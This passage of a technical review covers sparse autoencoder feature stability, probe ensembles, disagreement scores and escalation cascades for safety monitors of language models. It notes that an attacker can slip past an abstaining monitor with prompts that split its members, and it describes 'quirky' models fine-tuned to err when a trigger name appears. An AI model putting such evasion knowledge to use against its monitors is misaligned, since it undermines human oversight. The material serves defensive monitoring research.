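At about 60 active features, ReLU is much more stable than TopK but reconstructs less well. When their reconstruction is similar, at around 86%, ReLU is still more stable but needs nearly three times as many active features. Raising k makes TopK less stable, sometimes drastically. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, about 64% of features were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but almost none at k = 256.

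Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking in *Position*. Their measure, PW-MCC, is the average cosine similarity between features matched one-to-one, with no threshold. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 and were among the most consistent of seven variants, ahead of standard ReLU SAEs.

They support this with a theorem about when a sparse decomposition is unique. If every activation is an exact combination of k features, the data cover enough combinations, and no two such combinations produce the same activation, then any two dictionaries that fit must be identical up to order and scale. A TopK SAE enforces the limit of k. But the theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, and the TopK SAEs in the table leave 10% to 14% of the variance unexplained, so the theorem does not guarantee matching dictionaries on real activations.

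Rare features may account for much of the conflict. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many features that rarely activated, which lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term that reactivates inactive features. If rare features are the reason, the ranking depends as much on the training recipe as on the activation function, and a developer should measure stability for the recipe they use.

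### What the unstable features contribute

To test whether unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues masked them by setting their values in z to zero. Because unstable features activate on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, they masked four randomly chosen unstable features for every stable one. Even so, masking unstable features reduced explained variance only slightly, while masking stable ones reduced it much more. When they fed the masked reconstructions back into GPT-2, masking stable features also worsened next-token prediction far more.

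Automatic descriptions more often mention substrings for unstable features and phrases for stable ones. Among features with good descriptions, the word "substring" appears in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable feature activates on words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one on "no longer" and similar negations. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

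Masking measures an average effect over ordinary text, so an unstable feature may hardly affect average prediction and still be useful for detecting a rare kind of input.

### A defect, or an arbitrary choice of basis?

An unstable feature may mean that training failed to find something real, or found something that isn't there. It may also mean that there are several equally good ways to describe the same part of activation space.

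Suppose some activations are spread evenly in all directions within a plane. One run learns features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns features at 60°, 180° and 300°. Every activation in the plane is a combination of at most two features from either dictionary, so both reconstruct the data perfectly and neither is sparser. The two dictionaries span the same plane, but their closest features are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none match.

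Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic version of this case, with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a shared plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but a feature learned in the plane reappeared in another run with a probability of only about 0.25.

In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupy a smaller region than the stable ones. Their effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of vectors fills, was about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable features. The main directions of the unstable set in one run also accounted well for the unstable set in other runs. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, since any fixed subspace of 450 dimensions captures about 59% of the squared length of random vectors in 768 dimensions. Better evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise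 unstable features by their decoder vectors in one run. It did nearly as well on other runs, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.7. So the region is reproducible, but it is much larger than the plane in the example.

Song and colleagues show in another synthetic test that dictionaries can closely match the true features and still differ between runs. They gave SAEs 160 features to represent 80 true ones. The learned features matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but the PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77, because each run used its spare features differently. With 80 features for 800 true ones, the average cosine was 0.75 and the PW-MCC was 0.60. In that case the disagreement reflected a failure to recover the true features, because the dictionary was too small.

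The court-citation feature is consistent with the view that instability is a defect, because no single feature in a second run resembled it. But the second run may have represented it as a combination of several features, which a search for single neighbours would miss. A regression could help distinguish these possibilities by testing whether many features in the second run together predict the missing feature's value on new text. If they do, the second dictionary contains the information in another basis, and if they don't, it has lost it. Gerasimov and colleagues describe their subspace result as evidence for one mechanism and do not claim that it explains every unstable feature.

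If dictionaries differ between seeds because training has failed, a better training method should produce a more reliable list of features. If they differ because the choice of basis is arbitrary, no amount of training will identify a single correct basis, and researchers should make claims about the subspace instead.

### Stable scores can hide unstable features

Researchers usually judge an SAE by aggregate scores, such as the number of active features per token and how much the language model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. These scores can stay the same even when the features change.

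Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained three kinds of ReLU SAE on GPT-2. Ordinary SAEs were trained to reconstruct activations, end-to-end SAEs were trained only to preserve the language model's output, and a third kind was trained to preserve both the output and the activations in later layers. For each kind, the trade-off between sparsity and loss was much the same across two seeds, even though changing the seed also changed the data samples.

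The ordinary SAEs and the third kind also learned similar features with both seeds, but the purely end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones. Many dictionaries evidently preserve the output equally well, so the feature dictionary is underspecified. A researcher who compared only the aggregate scores would have concluded that all three methods were equally reproducible. The 2024 experiment used only two seeds, but its result for ordinary ReLU SAEs fits the later finding that they are more stable than TopK SAEs.

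### Ensembles, pools and constraints

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combine several SAEs into one. In naive bagging, they average the reconstructions of SAEs trained from different initial weights, which is equivalent to joining their dictionaries and scaling down the feature values. In boosting, they train each SAE on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. They compare ensembles of eight SAEs with a single SAE that has as many features as the whole ensemble.

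The stability score takes each feature's highest cosine with any feature in four other training runs, then averages over features. On Gemma 2-2B, the expanded SAE scored 0.268, boosting 0.583 and naive bagging 0.633. The comparison is fair because all three have the same number of features to match. Each feature in naive bagging comes from an ordinary run, so it is no more reproducible individually, but including more runs makes a match more likely. A feature with a 10% chance of reappearing in one SAE has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of reappearing in at least one of eight.

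The joined dictionary also contains near-copies of features, which make it harder to remove a concept. Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender information from a profession classifier by deleting 20 features. For professors and nurses, naive bagging scored 0.021 on a scale where 1 is complete success, compared with 0.047 for the expanded SAE and 0.066 for boosting. They suggest that naive bagging scored lower because copies of the deleted features remained.

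Gerasimov and colleagues build a pooled dictionary without near-duplicate features. They collect features from several runs, drop any with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool, and estimate how often each remaining feature reappears. They then fill a new SAE with the 16,384 most reproducible features and train it for about 2 million more tokens. The new SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one, and a modest number of source runs was enough to remove most of the unstable features. Accuracy when using a single feature as a classifier rose from 0.656 to 0.673, but results were slightly worse on two tests that delete small groups of features.

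This is the most promising remedy for a general-purpose dictionary, because it reduces reconstruction quality only slightly. But the extra training made some features less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruction. Selecting features by reproducibility also tends to exclude rare ones, which a safety monitor may need.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricts where features can lie. Its dictionary is D = WA, where A is a matrix of activations and each row of W is non-negative and sums to 1, so every feature is a weighted average of real activations. A relaxed version allows small departures. Fel and colleagues report that the relaxed version is far more stable than ordinary SAEs on vision models and reconstructs about as well. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from the archetypal method on text activations,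 so its value for language models is unproven. A constraint can also make runs agree on the wrong features, just as a converged logistic-regression probe makes the same mistakes with every seed.

### What to report about a dictionary

Song and colleagues ask researchers to report consistency between runs as routinely as reconstruction error, and to break it down by how often features activate. In their own results, features that activated fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their counterparts, while the most frequent features averaged 0.96. Matched features with higher cosines also had more similar descriptions. When a language model rated the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged below 2.

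A single score is hard to interpret without its definition, as the main published figures show:

| Study | Figure | What it measures | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 30% | Share of features matched in encoder and decoder between two runs | Llama 3 8B |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 0.75 | Average share of features with a decoder match in another run | GPT-2 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.80 | Average cosine after one-to-one assignment | Pythia-160M |
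| Fel and colleagues | About 0.5 | Average cosine after one-to-one assignment | DINOv2, a vision model |
| Gadgil and colleagues | 0.63 | Average of the best cosine across four other runs (ensembles of eight) | Gemma 2-2B |

Fel and colleagues interpret their average cosine of 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts survived and half were replaced. But the average would also be 0.5 if every feature had moved by 60°, so a report should show the distribution of cosines as well as the average.

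A report of how many features survive a change of seed should give the matching rule and threshold, the dictionary size, the number of active features and the number of training tokens, since these all affect the result. As with probes, readers also need to know how many runs there were and what differed between them. A control on a randomly initialised model shows how much apparent stability the method produces when the model has learned nothing.

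### Monitors that rely on one feature

A monitor can consist of a single SAE feature and a threshold. Its weights are fixed once it is deployed, so its outputs don't depend on whether SAEs trained with other seeds learn the same feature. The seed matters when the developer updates the language model and has to train a new SAE, when another team tries to reproduce the monitor, or when someone treats the feature as a concept that the language model itself uses.

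Suppose the harmful concept lies at 60° in the earlier plane. In the dictionary with a feature at 60°, a harmful activation of length 1 gives that feature a value of 1, so a monitor can use that feature alone. In the other dictionary, the same activation gives a value of 1 to both the feature at 0° and the feature at 120°. A harmless activation at 0° also gives the 0° feature a value of 1, so a monitor that reads only that feature would flag both activations. It needs both features to tell them apart. A linear probe with weights (0.5, 0.87), which point along 60°, scores the harmful activation at 1 and the harmless one at 0.5, whichever dictionary the developer has trained.

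Gadgil and colleagues' tests of concept detection give some support for using more than one feature. They trained a classifier on the one feature that best separated the training examples. With boosted ensembles on Pythia-70M, this classifier was 62.4% accurate at telling one-star from five-star reviews and 75.9% accurate at classifying news topics. With the best two features, accuracy rose to 65.8% and 80.3%. Each figure is an average over five runs with an uncertainty of about 2 to 4 points, so the gain is small for reviews and clearer for news. These concepts are easy and common, so the results are weak evidence about rare ones such as deception.

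A developer who still wants a single-feature monitor should retrain the SAE and test the feature's counterparts as monitors. Matching decoders, as Gerasimov and colleagues do, is not enough, because the encoder determines when a feature activates. The developer should run each counterpart on the same labelled inputs and set its threshold by the same rule, so that the verdicts are comparable. If ten new SAEs all contain a counterpart and the counterparts give nearly the same verdicts, the monitor is likely to survive most retraining. If counterparts are missing or disagree, a probe on the activations, or on a group of related features, is a safer choice.

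## What does disagreement say about a single input?

A deployed monitor evaluates one input at a time, usually without a label to check its output against. A developer who has kept several versions of a probe can run all of them on that input and compute a disagreement score, which measures how far apart their outputs are.

### Three disagreement scores

The simplest score is the vote split, the share of members that disagree with the majority. If two of five members flag an input, the vote split is 0.4. It doesn't measure how strongly each member scores the input, and with five members it can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4.

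The variance of the members' scores takes the size of the differences into account. Suppose that there are K linear probes, that member k has weights wₖ and that the average weights are w̄. On an input x, the member's score differs from the average score by (wₖ − w̄)·x. Squaring these differences and averaging them gives

variance = x′Cx, with C = (1/K) Σ (wₖ − w̄)(wₖ − w̄)′

where the prime marks a transpose and C is the covariance matrix of the members' weights. (A bias counts as one more weight, on an extra coordinate that always equals 1.)

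For the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the two-coordinate example, the variance x′Cx is (x₁ − x₂)²/4. It equals 4 on the lie outside role-play at (1, −3) and 1 on the training example at (1, 3). Both probes flag the training example, but the variance there is not zero because the second probe's scores are three times as large as the first's. Dividing each probe's scores by their standard deviation on the training data corrects for this, making the variance 0 on the training example and 1 on the lie outside role-play.

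Mutual information works with probabilities instead of raw scores. If a member gives a probability p that the input is positive, the entropy of its output is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 bits when the member is certain and 1 bit when p is 0.5. The mutual information is the entropy of the members' average probability minus the average of their entropies.

Suppose five members give 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The first four outputs each have an entropy of 0.469 bits and the last has 1 bit, so the average entropy is 0.575 bits. The mutual information is 1 − 0.575, or about 0.42 bits. If all five members give 0.5, the average is again 0.5, but the average entropy is now 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. The average prediction alone cannot distinguish the first case, where the members have learned different rules,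 from the second, where they all score the input as borderline.

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, describe the usual interpretation of this split. The average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input, and the mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, which a better model could remove. They also point out that the two estimates correlate strongly in practice, and that models may disagree because of missing context, the wording of a prompt or a real conflict of values. A high score therefore does not identify why the members disagree.

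Vote split and mutual information can rank the same inputs differently. Outputs of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 have the largest possible vote split, 0.5, but a mutual information of only 0.0003 bits. Outputs of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.6 have a vote split of 0 and a mutual information of 0.19 bits. The vote split more directly measures whether retraining would change the verdict, while mutual information can also reflect differences in confidence among members that vote the same way.

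Like any estimate of spread, all three are noisy with few members. With five members and normally distributed scores, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 70% of the true variance. An ensemble large enough to estimate the average spread over a test set may therefore be too small to rank individual inputs by their spread.

### Setting a threshold and handling flagged inputs

If reviewers' time is the main constraint, a developer can set the threshold without any labels. Suppose a monitor receives 10,000 inputs a day and people can review 200 of them, or 2%. The developer computes disagreement scores for 5,000 recent inputs not used in training and sets the threshold at the 100th highest score, because 100 is 2% of 5,000. On similar traffic, the monitor should flag about 160 to 240 inputs on an average day, allowing for sampling error. With a sample of only 500, that range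 would widen to about 80 to 320.

The held-out inputs should come from the target distribution. Members usually agree on source data, so a threshold set there may be far too low in real use and flag many more inputs than people can review. Vote splits also make it hard to match a review budget exactly, since many inputs have the same score. A developer can break these ties by variance.

A review budget determines how many inputs people see, but those inputs may not be the ones that the monitor gets wrong. If some target inputs have labels, the developer can calculate the error rate among the inputs below each possible threshold. If lowering the threshold flags more inputs but hardly reduces this error rate, the score does not distinguish the monitor's errors from its correct classifications. The developer can also use the labels to choose a threshold by weighing the harm from missed errors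 against the effort of unnecessary reviews. The threshold should be fixed before the final test. Wawer and Chudziak, for example, chose theirs on 200 labelled items and tested on another 1,000.

The monitor can then abstain from giving a verdict on a flagged input. The developer has to decide in advance whether such inputs go through. If they do, an attacker can get past the monitor by writing prompts on which its members disagree.

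Another option is to escalate the input to a slower but more accurate judge, such as a large language model or a person. A person can also label the input so that the developer can add it to the training data. A single label can rule out a wrong probe, as a positive label on (1, −3) does in the two-coordinate example.

### Estimating disagreement without training an ensemble

Two older methods estimate how much an ensemble's members would disagree, without having to train the ensemble. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, start with one trained network and look for small changes to its weights that leave the training loss almost the same. If such changes alter the prediction on a new input, the training data do not determine that prediction.

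They find these changes using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are directions in which a small change of weights quickly raises the loss. The remaining directions are nearly flat. For a new input x, Madras and colleagues calculate the gradient g(x), which measures how fast the prediction changes as each weight changes. They remove the part of the gradient that lies along the steep directions and take the length of the rest:

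E(x) = ‖(I − UU′) g(x)‖

The columns of U are the m steepest eigenvectors. Madras and colleagues prove that this score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction under small random changes to the weights within the flat directions.

For a linear probe, the gradient of the score w·x with respect to w is x. In the two-coordinate example, both training points lie along (1, 3), so that direction is steep and the perpendicular direction (3, −1) is flat. E(x) is 0 on the training points and 6/√10, or about 1.9, on (1, −3), the lie outside role-play. The method therefore flags this lie, although a hundred converged logistic-regression probes would all agree on it.

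This example also shows that a high score does not always mean the probe is wrong. For a linear probe, the score measures how much of an activation lies in directions where the training activations hardly vary. An ordinary text in an unfamiliar language could score highly for that reason alone, even if the probe classifies it correctly.

Madras and colleagues compared their score with the actual spread of 20 networks trained with different seeds, and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.87 on four small tabular datasets. They also ran a harder test, similar to the problem with role-play, on photographs of celebrities. They trained classifiers to recognise one annotated attribute, such as "male", using only photographs in which it matched an unrelated one, such as eyeglasses. The classifiers misclassified 1% to 6% of new photographs where the attributes matched and 90% to 98% of those where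 they did not.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting photographs whose attributes did not match. The loss version of the score uses the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the prediction. Since the true label is unknown, it takes the lowest result across all possible labels.

| Attribute to recognise, and matched attribute | Local ensemble (loss version) | Local ensemble (prediction version) | Low confidence of the same classifier |
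|---|---|---|---|
| Male, eyeglasses | 0.770 | 0.364 | 0.738 |
| Male, hat | 0.684 | 0.544 | 0.677 |
| Attractive, eyeglasses | 0.454 | 0.519 | 0.461 |
| Attractive, hat | 0.456 | 0.582 | 0.433 |

The loss version was at most slightly better than the classifier's own confidence on the first two tasks, and both were worse than chance on the other two. The method did better at choosing images to label. Madras and colleagues started with 20 labelled images of digits or clothing and added ten per round. Choosing the images with the highest scores reduced errors more than choosing at random.

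They tested whole networks, not activation probes, and acknowledge that local ensembles do not fully replace trained ones. The method covers only weights close to those of one trained network, so it misses solutions in other low-loss regions. This limitation matters less for a penalised logistic-regression probe, whose loss has only one minimum.

Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023) did test probes, in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*. Their method calculates a probability distribution over all the linear probes that might be right. The distribution starts out broad, and each labelled example narrows it in the direction of that example's activation. The method actually uses two linear functions, one for evidence that the input is positive and one for evidence that it is negative. An approximation gives the weights of both functions a normal distribution with an exact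 formula, so the method doesn't need to train ensemble members one by one.

The variance of the score again has the form x′Cx, but C now comes from a formula instead of a sample of trained probes. In a simplified version, the weights start as independent normal variables with variance 1, and each label is a reading of the probe's score with noise of variance 1. Then

C = (I + Σ xᵢxᵢ′)⁻¹

where the sum runs over the training examples. The two training points reduce the variance of the weights along (1, 3) from 1 to 1/21 and leave it at 1 along the perpendicular direction. The variance of the score is therefore about 0.48 on the training points and 3.9 on (1, −3). Like local ensembles, the method therefore gives a warning about the lie outside role-play.

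Wang and colleagues report the probe's uncertainty about the probability of a positive label separately from the probability itself. For an image of an olive, their probe gave a 57% probability of "fruit", with low uncertainty about that figure. In an older survey, about 60% of people called an olive a fruit. The uncertainty was much higher when the probe had to classify an olive on a tree as a "blicket" or not, because "blicket" was an invented concept for which it had seen hardly any examples.

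They compared the method with an ensemble of 100 linear probes, each fitted to a bootstrap resample of the same data. They created fuzzy concepts by randomly changing some positive labels to negative. Their method's probabilities correlated better with the true label probabilities than the ensemble's did at every training set size. When the true probability was 0.5, the ensemble gave probabilities near 0 or 1 once it had eight or more examples. It also appeared more certain with two examples than with more, perhaps because resampling two examples can produce only three different training sets.

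Wang and colleagues then used the variance to detect unfamiliar images, and it did about as well as the best other method they tried. But the unfamiliar images were uniform random noise, which looks nothing like a photograph. A long prompt containing one harmful request is much closer to ordinary traffic, so this experiment is weak evidence that a monitor would flag such a prompt as unfamiliar.

### Disagreement between layers

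Ensemble members can also read different layers of the same language model. Some disagreement between layers is normal, because early layers often lack information that later layers contain. An anomaly detector therefore has to learn the usual pattern of scores across layers and flag departures from it.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested such a detector on models with a built-in fault. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, when given an addition problem with Bob's name, the model learned to accept a result if it equals the true sum with its first digit increased by one.

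Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at every layer on Alice's easiest questions. For each new question, they collected the probes' scores into one vector s. They had already calculated the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these vectors on Alice's easy questions, and they used the Mahalanobis distance as the anomaly score:

distance = √((s − μ)′ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Suppose two layers' scores each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. Scores of (1, 1) fit the usual pattern and have a distance of 1.0. Scores of (1, −1) are just as ordinary individually, but the two scores rarely differ this much, so the distance is 4.5. The distance is also large when both scores are extreme in the same direction, as with (5, 5), so it measures more than disagreement.

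The detector had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions without seeing any examples of Bob's behaviour. The average AUROC was 0.94 with logistic-regression probes, and the best probing methods reached 0.95. Results were weaker on three datasets (science questions, capital cities and book authors), where the models' behaviour differed less between Alice and Bob.

These AUROCs compare hard questions only with other hard questions. They would stay high even if all hard questions looked unusual next to the easy ones. But a threshold set on easy questions might then flag nearly every hard question, including those the model answers truthfully. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

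EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, later reported that the first result did not fully hold up. In the original test, a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising the name in the prompt. For the new test, the researchers used several names for each character and kept the test names out of the trusted data. The detector based on layer probes then did significantly worse.

EleutherAI also tried many other detectors on the new test. The best detector that could score each input as it arrived used the Mahalanobis distance of the activations, without probes, and had an average AUROC of 0.87. Another method reached 0.94, but it needed a large batch of unlabelled test inputs before it could score any of them. No method worked reliably on the science question and review sentiment datasets. The science questions were an especially unfair test, because over 95% of the easy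 answers were "true" and over 95% of the hard answers were "false".

A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements reached only 0.64. A test of how much the model's answers shifted when the researchers reworded the prompt scored 0.51, no better than chance.

The Mahalanobis distance of the activations had an AUROC of about 0.87 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.86 where they give different answers. So it detected that the model was in its Bob mode, whether or not this changed the answer. Such a signal could be a useful reason to investigate, but it does not estimate the probability that the answer is wrong.

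### Is one probe's confidence enough?

A probe's scores are less certain near its threshold than far from it, so one probe can already flag inputs it may get wrong. Disagreement between probes is worth computing only if it finds errors that distance from the threshold misses.

The two signals overlap. If the members' scores on an input are roughly normal, with mean m measured from the threshold and standard deviation s, the expected share of members on the minority side is

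Φ(−|m|/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When s is the same for every input, ranking inputs by this share is equivalent to ranking them by how close the average score is to the threshold, so the ensemble adds little. When s varies, it can add a lot. With a mean score of 2, only about 2% of members dissent if s is 1, but 31% do if s is 4.

*Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* by Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) reports a clear gain from disagreement when training labels may be wrong. Nagaraj and colleagues estimate how likely each label is to be wrong, flip labels at random with those probabilities and train a new model on each altered dataset. An input's disagreement score is the share of these models whose prediction differs from the original model's.

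They applied the method to 992 laboratory experiments that looked for enhancers, stretches of DNA that regulate genes. A logistic regression with 13 input variables predicted which experiments would succeed. When it abstained on the 20% of cases with the most disagreement, the hit rate (the share of chosen experiments that succeeded) was 10.7% higher than when it abstained on the cases with the lowest confidence. This is one small dataset, and the method needs a good estimate of the label noise. For a probe, that estimate may be available if a language model labelled the training data and people have checked a sample of the labels.

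*One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) reports contrary evidence. Language models often come in compressed copies that store each weight with fewer bits. Khan and T tested whether disagreement between an 8-bit copy and a more compressed copy of the same model reveals wrong answers, using two small Qwen3 models and 8,398 multiple-choice questions.

For the smaller model, the entropy of the 8-bit copy's own answer detected errors with an AUROC of 0.682, and the best disagreement score reached 0.684, a difference well within sampling error. The larger model showed no gain either. Adding disagreement to several measures of the small model's confidence raised AUROC by only 0.009. Ensemble members also need to be individually competent. With too much compression, disagreement indicated correct answers instead of errors, because a 3-bit copy answered almost at random and so disagreed most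 with the 8-bit copy's confident answers, which were more often right.

Running the 8-bit copy a second time with the answer options reordered worked better, with an AUROC of 0.732, but required another full pass through the model. When Khan and T used each score to decide which questions to send to the larger model, entropy gave the best results for the same total computation, because it required no extra pass and so allowed them to send more questions to the larger model.

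Wawer and Chudziak found that disagreement had a small advantage over stated confidence in content moderation. They asked one language model whether to remove a comment from each of five perspectives, such as protecting users from harm or protecting free expression. The entropy of the five votes predicted which comments human annotators disagreed about with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.61 for a single agent's stated confidence. Sampling one agent ten times and measuring how consistent its answers were gave 0.64, so most of the gain did not require different perspectives. These AUROCs measure how well each method predicts disagreement between people, which is different from predicting a wrong verdict.

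None of these three comparisons tested activation probes. Nagaraj and colleagues used models of tabular data, Khan and T used compressed language models, and Wawer and Chudziak used prompted language models. Wang and colleagues compared the spread of bootstrapped probes with the confidence of a single probe, but only for detecting random noise. The evidence about compute also transfers poorly to probes, because a second linear probe takes far less compute than a second pass through a language model.

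The most realistic test of a probe that escalates doubtful inputs uses one probe and no disagreement score. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues combined their rolling attention probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. Inputs that the probe scores below the lower threshold pass as harmless, those above the upper threshold count as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest.

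Kramár and colleagues first tried a symmetric band around the probe's normal threshold, then a more general method that sets the band's two thresholds independently. When the language model, Flash, decided about 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower weighted error than the probe alone (2.6%) or Flash alone (2.0%). A cheaper cascade still beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. However, most of the error bars overlap, and they chose the best operating point on the test data. The result is good evidence that a single score can save a lot of computation, but weaker evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash.

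A cascade based on one score cannot help when the probe is confidently wrong. In the two-coordinate example, the probe (0, 1) scores the lie outside role-play at −3, so with thresholds at −1 and +1 the lie would never reach the language model. Comparing this probe with (1, 0) would reveal that the two disagree. If both probes score an input at zero, they do not disagree, but either score alone correctly shows that the input is uncertain. Disagreement and a single score therefore help with different errors, and neither can catch an error that all members make confidently.

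A developer can combine the average score with disagreement by escalating an input to the language model if its average score is near the threshold or the ensemble members disagree strongly about it. To test whether disagreement helps, the developer should compare this rule with one that uses only the average score but escalates a wider band around the threshold, so that both rules escalate the same share of inputs. Otherwise the combined rule may look better only because it escalates more inputs. Kramár and colleagues already have 100 seeds of each architecture, so they could run this comparison without training more probes.

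### The cost of running several probes

K linear probes on the same layer need only one small matrix multiplication. The developer stacks their weights as the rows of a K × d matrix W and computes all K scores as Wx, where x is the activation and d is its length. Ten probes on a 4,096-dimensional activation require about 41,000 multiplications per token, which adds about 0.0005% to the roughly 8 billion that a language model with 8 billion parameters needs. If the probes average their scores over all tokens, the developer can average the activations first and multiply by W once per prompt.

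The variance x′Cx is also easy to compute because it is the variance of the K scores in Wx. Multiplying by the full matrix C would take about 17 million operations for an activation of this size. Probes with hidden layers or attention need more computation because each member has to do its own calculation, and a detector that compares layers has to read activations from all of them.

Escalation is likely to cost much more than the ensemble. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than 1/10,000 as much as a language-model classifier, so running 100 probes on every input costs no more than sending 1% of inputs to the language model. If disagreement lets the developer escalate 7% of inputs instead of 8% at the same error rate, the savings cover the cost of all 100 probes.

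## Does agreement between probes mean they are right?

If a hundred versions of a probe classify an input the same way, retraining is unlikely to change the result, but all hundred may be wrong. Their agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that they make different errors, and measuring how much their errors differ requires labels or an assumption that replaces them.

### When disagreement equals error

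The best case for trusting agreement comes from *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021). They trained pairs of image classifiers, counted how often the two gave different labels to unlabelled test images, and found that this disagreement rate was close to the error rate. If two classifiers each have an error rate of ε, their disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0, when they make identical errors, to 2ε, when they never err on the same image. Nakkiran and Bansal had already found in 2020 that the rate is near ε for networks trained on separate datasets. Jiang and colleagues showed that this roughly holds even when the networks share all their training data and differ only in the seed.

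The table gives their averages for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| What differed between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

With shared training data, disagreement was about 3 points too low. In other settings, the error was up to about 1.3 times the disagreement.

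Jiang and colleagues explain the match between disagreement and error by calibration. An ensemble is calibrated if, among the inputs that a fraction q of possible runs would label positive, a fraction q really are positive, for every q. They prove that when the ensemble is calibrated, the expected disagreement between two runs equals the expected error of one.

For two classes the proof is short. Two independent runs disagree on one of these inputs if the first says positive and the second negative, or the reverse, which has probability

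q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Calibration means that a fraction q of the inputs are positive, and a run gets those wrong with probability 1 − q. The remaining 1 − q are negative, and a run gets those wrong with probability q. The error rate is therefore also q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q. The two rates match for every q, so they match over the whole distribution.

For example, if 80% of runs label each input in a group positive, two runs disagree on 32% of the inputs. If 80% of the inputs are positive, a run's error rate is also 32%. If only half are positive, the error rate is 50%, but the disagreement is still 32%.

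Disagreement equals error only on average, not on each input. Many inputs have more disagreement than error and many have less, and these differences cancel out in the average. So even where the result holds, it can be used to estimate how often a probe is wrong over a batch, but it doesn't identify which inputs the probe gets wrong, as a per-input disagreement score is meant to do.

The calibration condition is also strongest where a developer would like to rely on it, which is when all runs agree. At q = 1, every run classifies the input as positive, and calibration requires every such input to be positive, so the theorem assumes that unanimous predictions are always right.

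### The reply from Kirsch and Gal

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, rewrite the proof in a few lines of probability and draw a less hopeful conclusion. The expected disagreement is the error rate the ensemble would have if its probabilities were right. It equals the true error rate when those probabilities are right on average. The same argument applies to a single probe that outputs probabilities, so the theorem doesn't depend on having several members.

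Their main objection is that the method is circular. Checking that an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, and anyone with those labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think calibration is a fair assumption when the test data resemble the training data.

Kirsch and Gal then tested whether calibration carries over to new data. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated the ensemble on two test sets, CIFAR-10's own and CINIC-10, which adds downsized ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Calibration got worse on both test sets as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. So calibration was least reliable on the inputs where a developer most needs an error estimate.

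This undermines the explanation more than the observation, because in the same experiment error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between them levelled off instead of growing. Jiang and colleagues also tested large shifts, using a dataset with four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and training on one kind at a time. For pre-trained networks, disagreement roughly matched error on nine of the twelve shifts from one kind to another. The failures included the shifts from photographs to cartoons and to sketches. Disagreement often tracks error, but nobody can tell in advance on which shifts it will fail to.

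Two results from earlier in this report fit the equality poorly even on familiar data. The hundred BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues trained were wrong on about 16% of ordinary test examples, but two copies disagreed on only 6.9%. The ImageNet classifiers in D'Amour and colleagues' study were wrong on about 24% of examples and disagreed on 16%. The BERT copies are the closer analogy to probes because they share pre-trained weights. Their disagreement would have been useless for estimating error on passive sentences, because every copy was wrong at least 96% of the time, so no two could have disagreed about entailment on more than 8% of the sentences.

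### Extrapolating along a line

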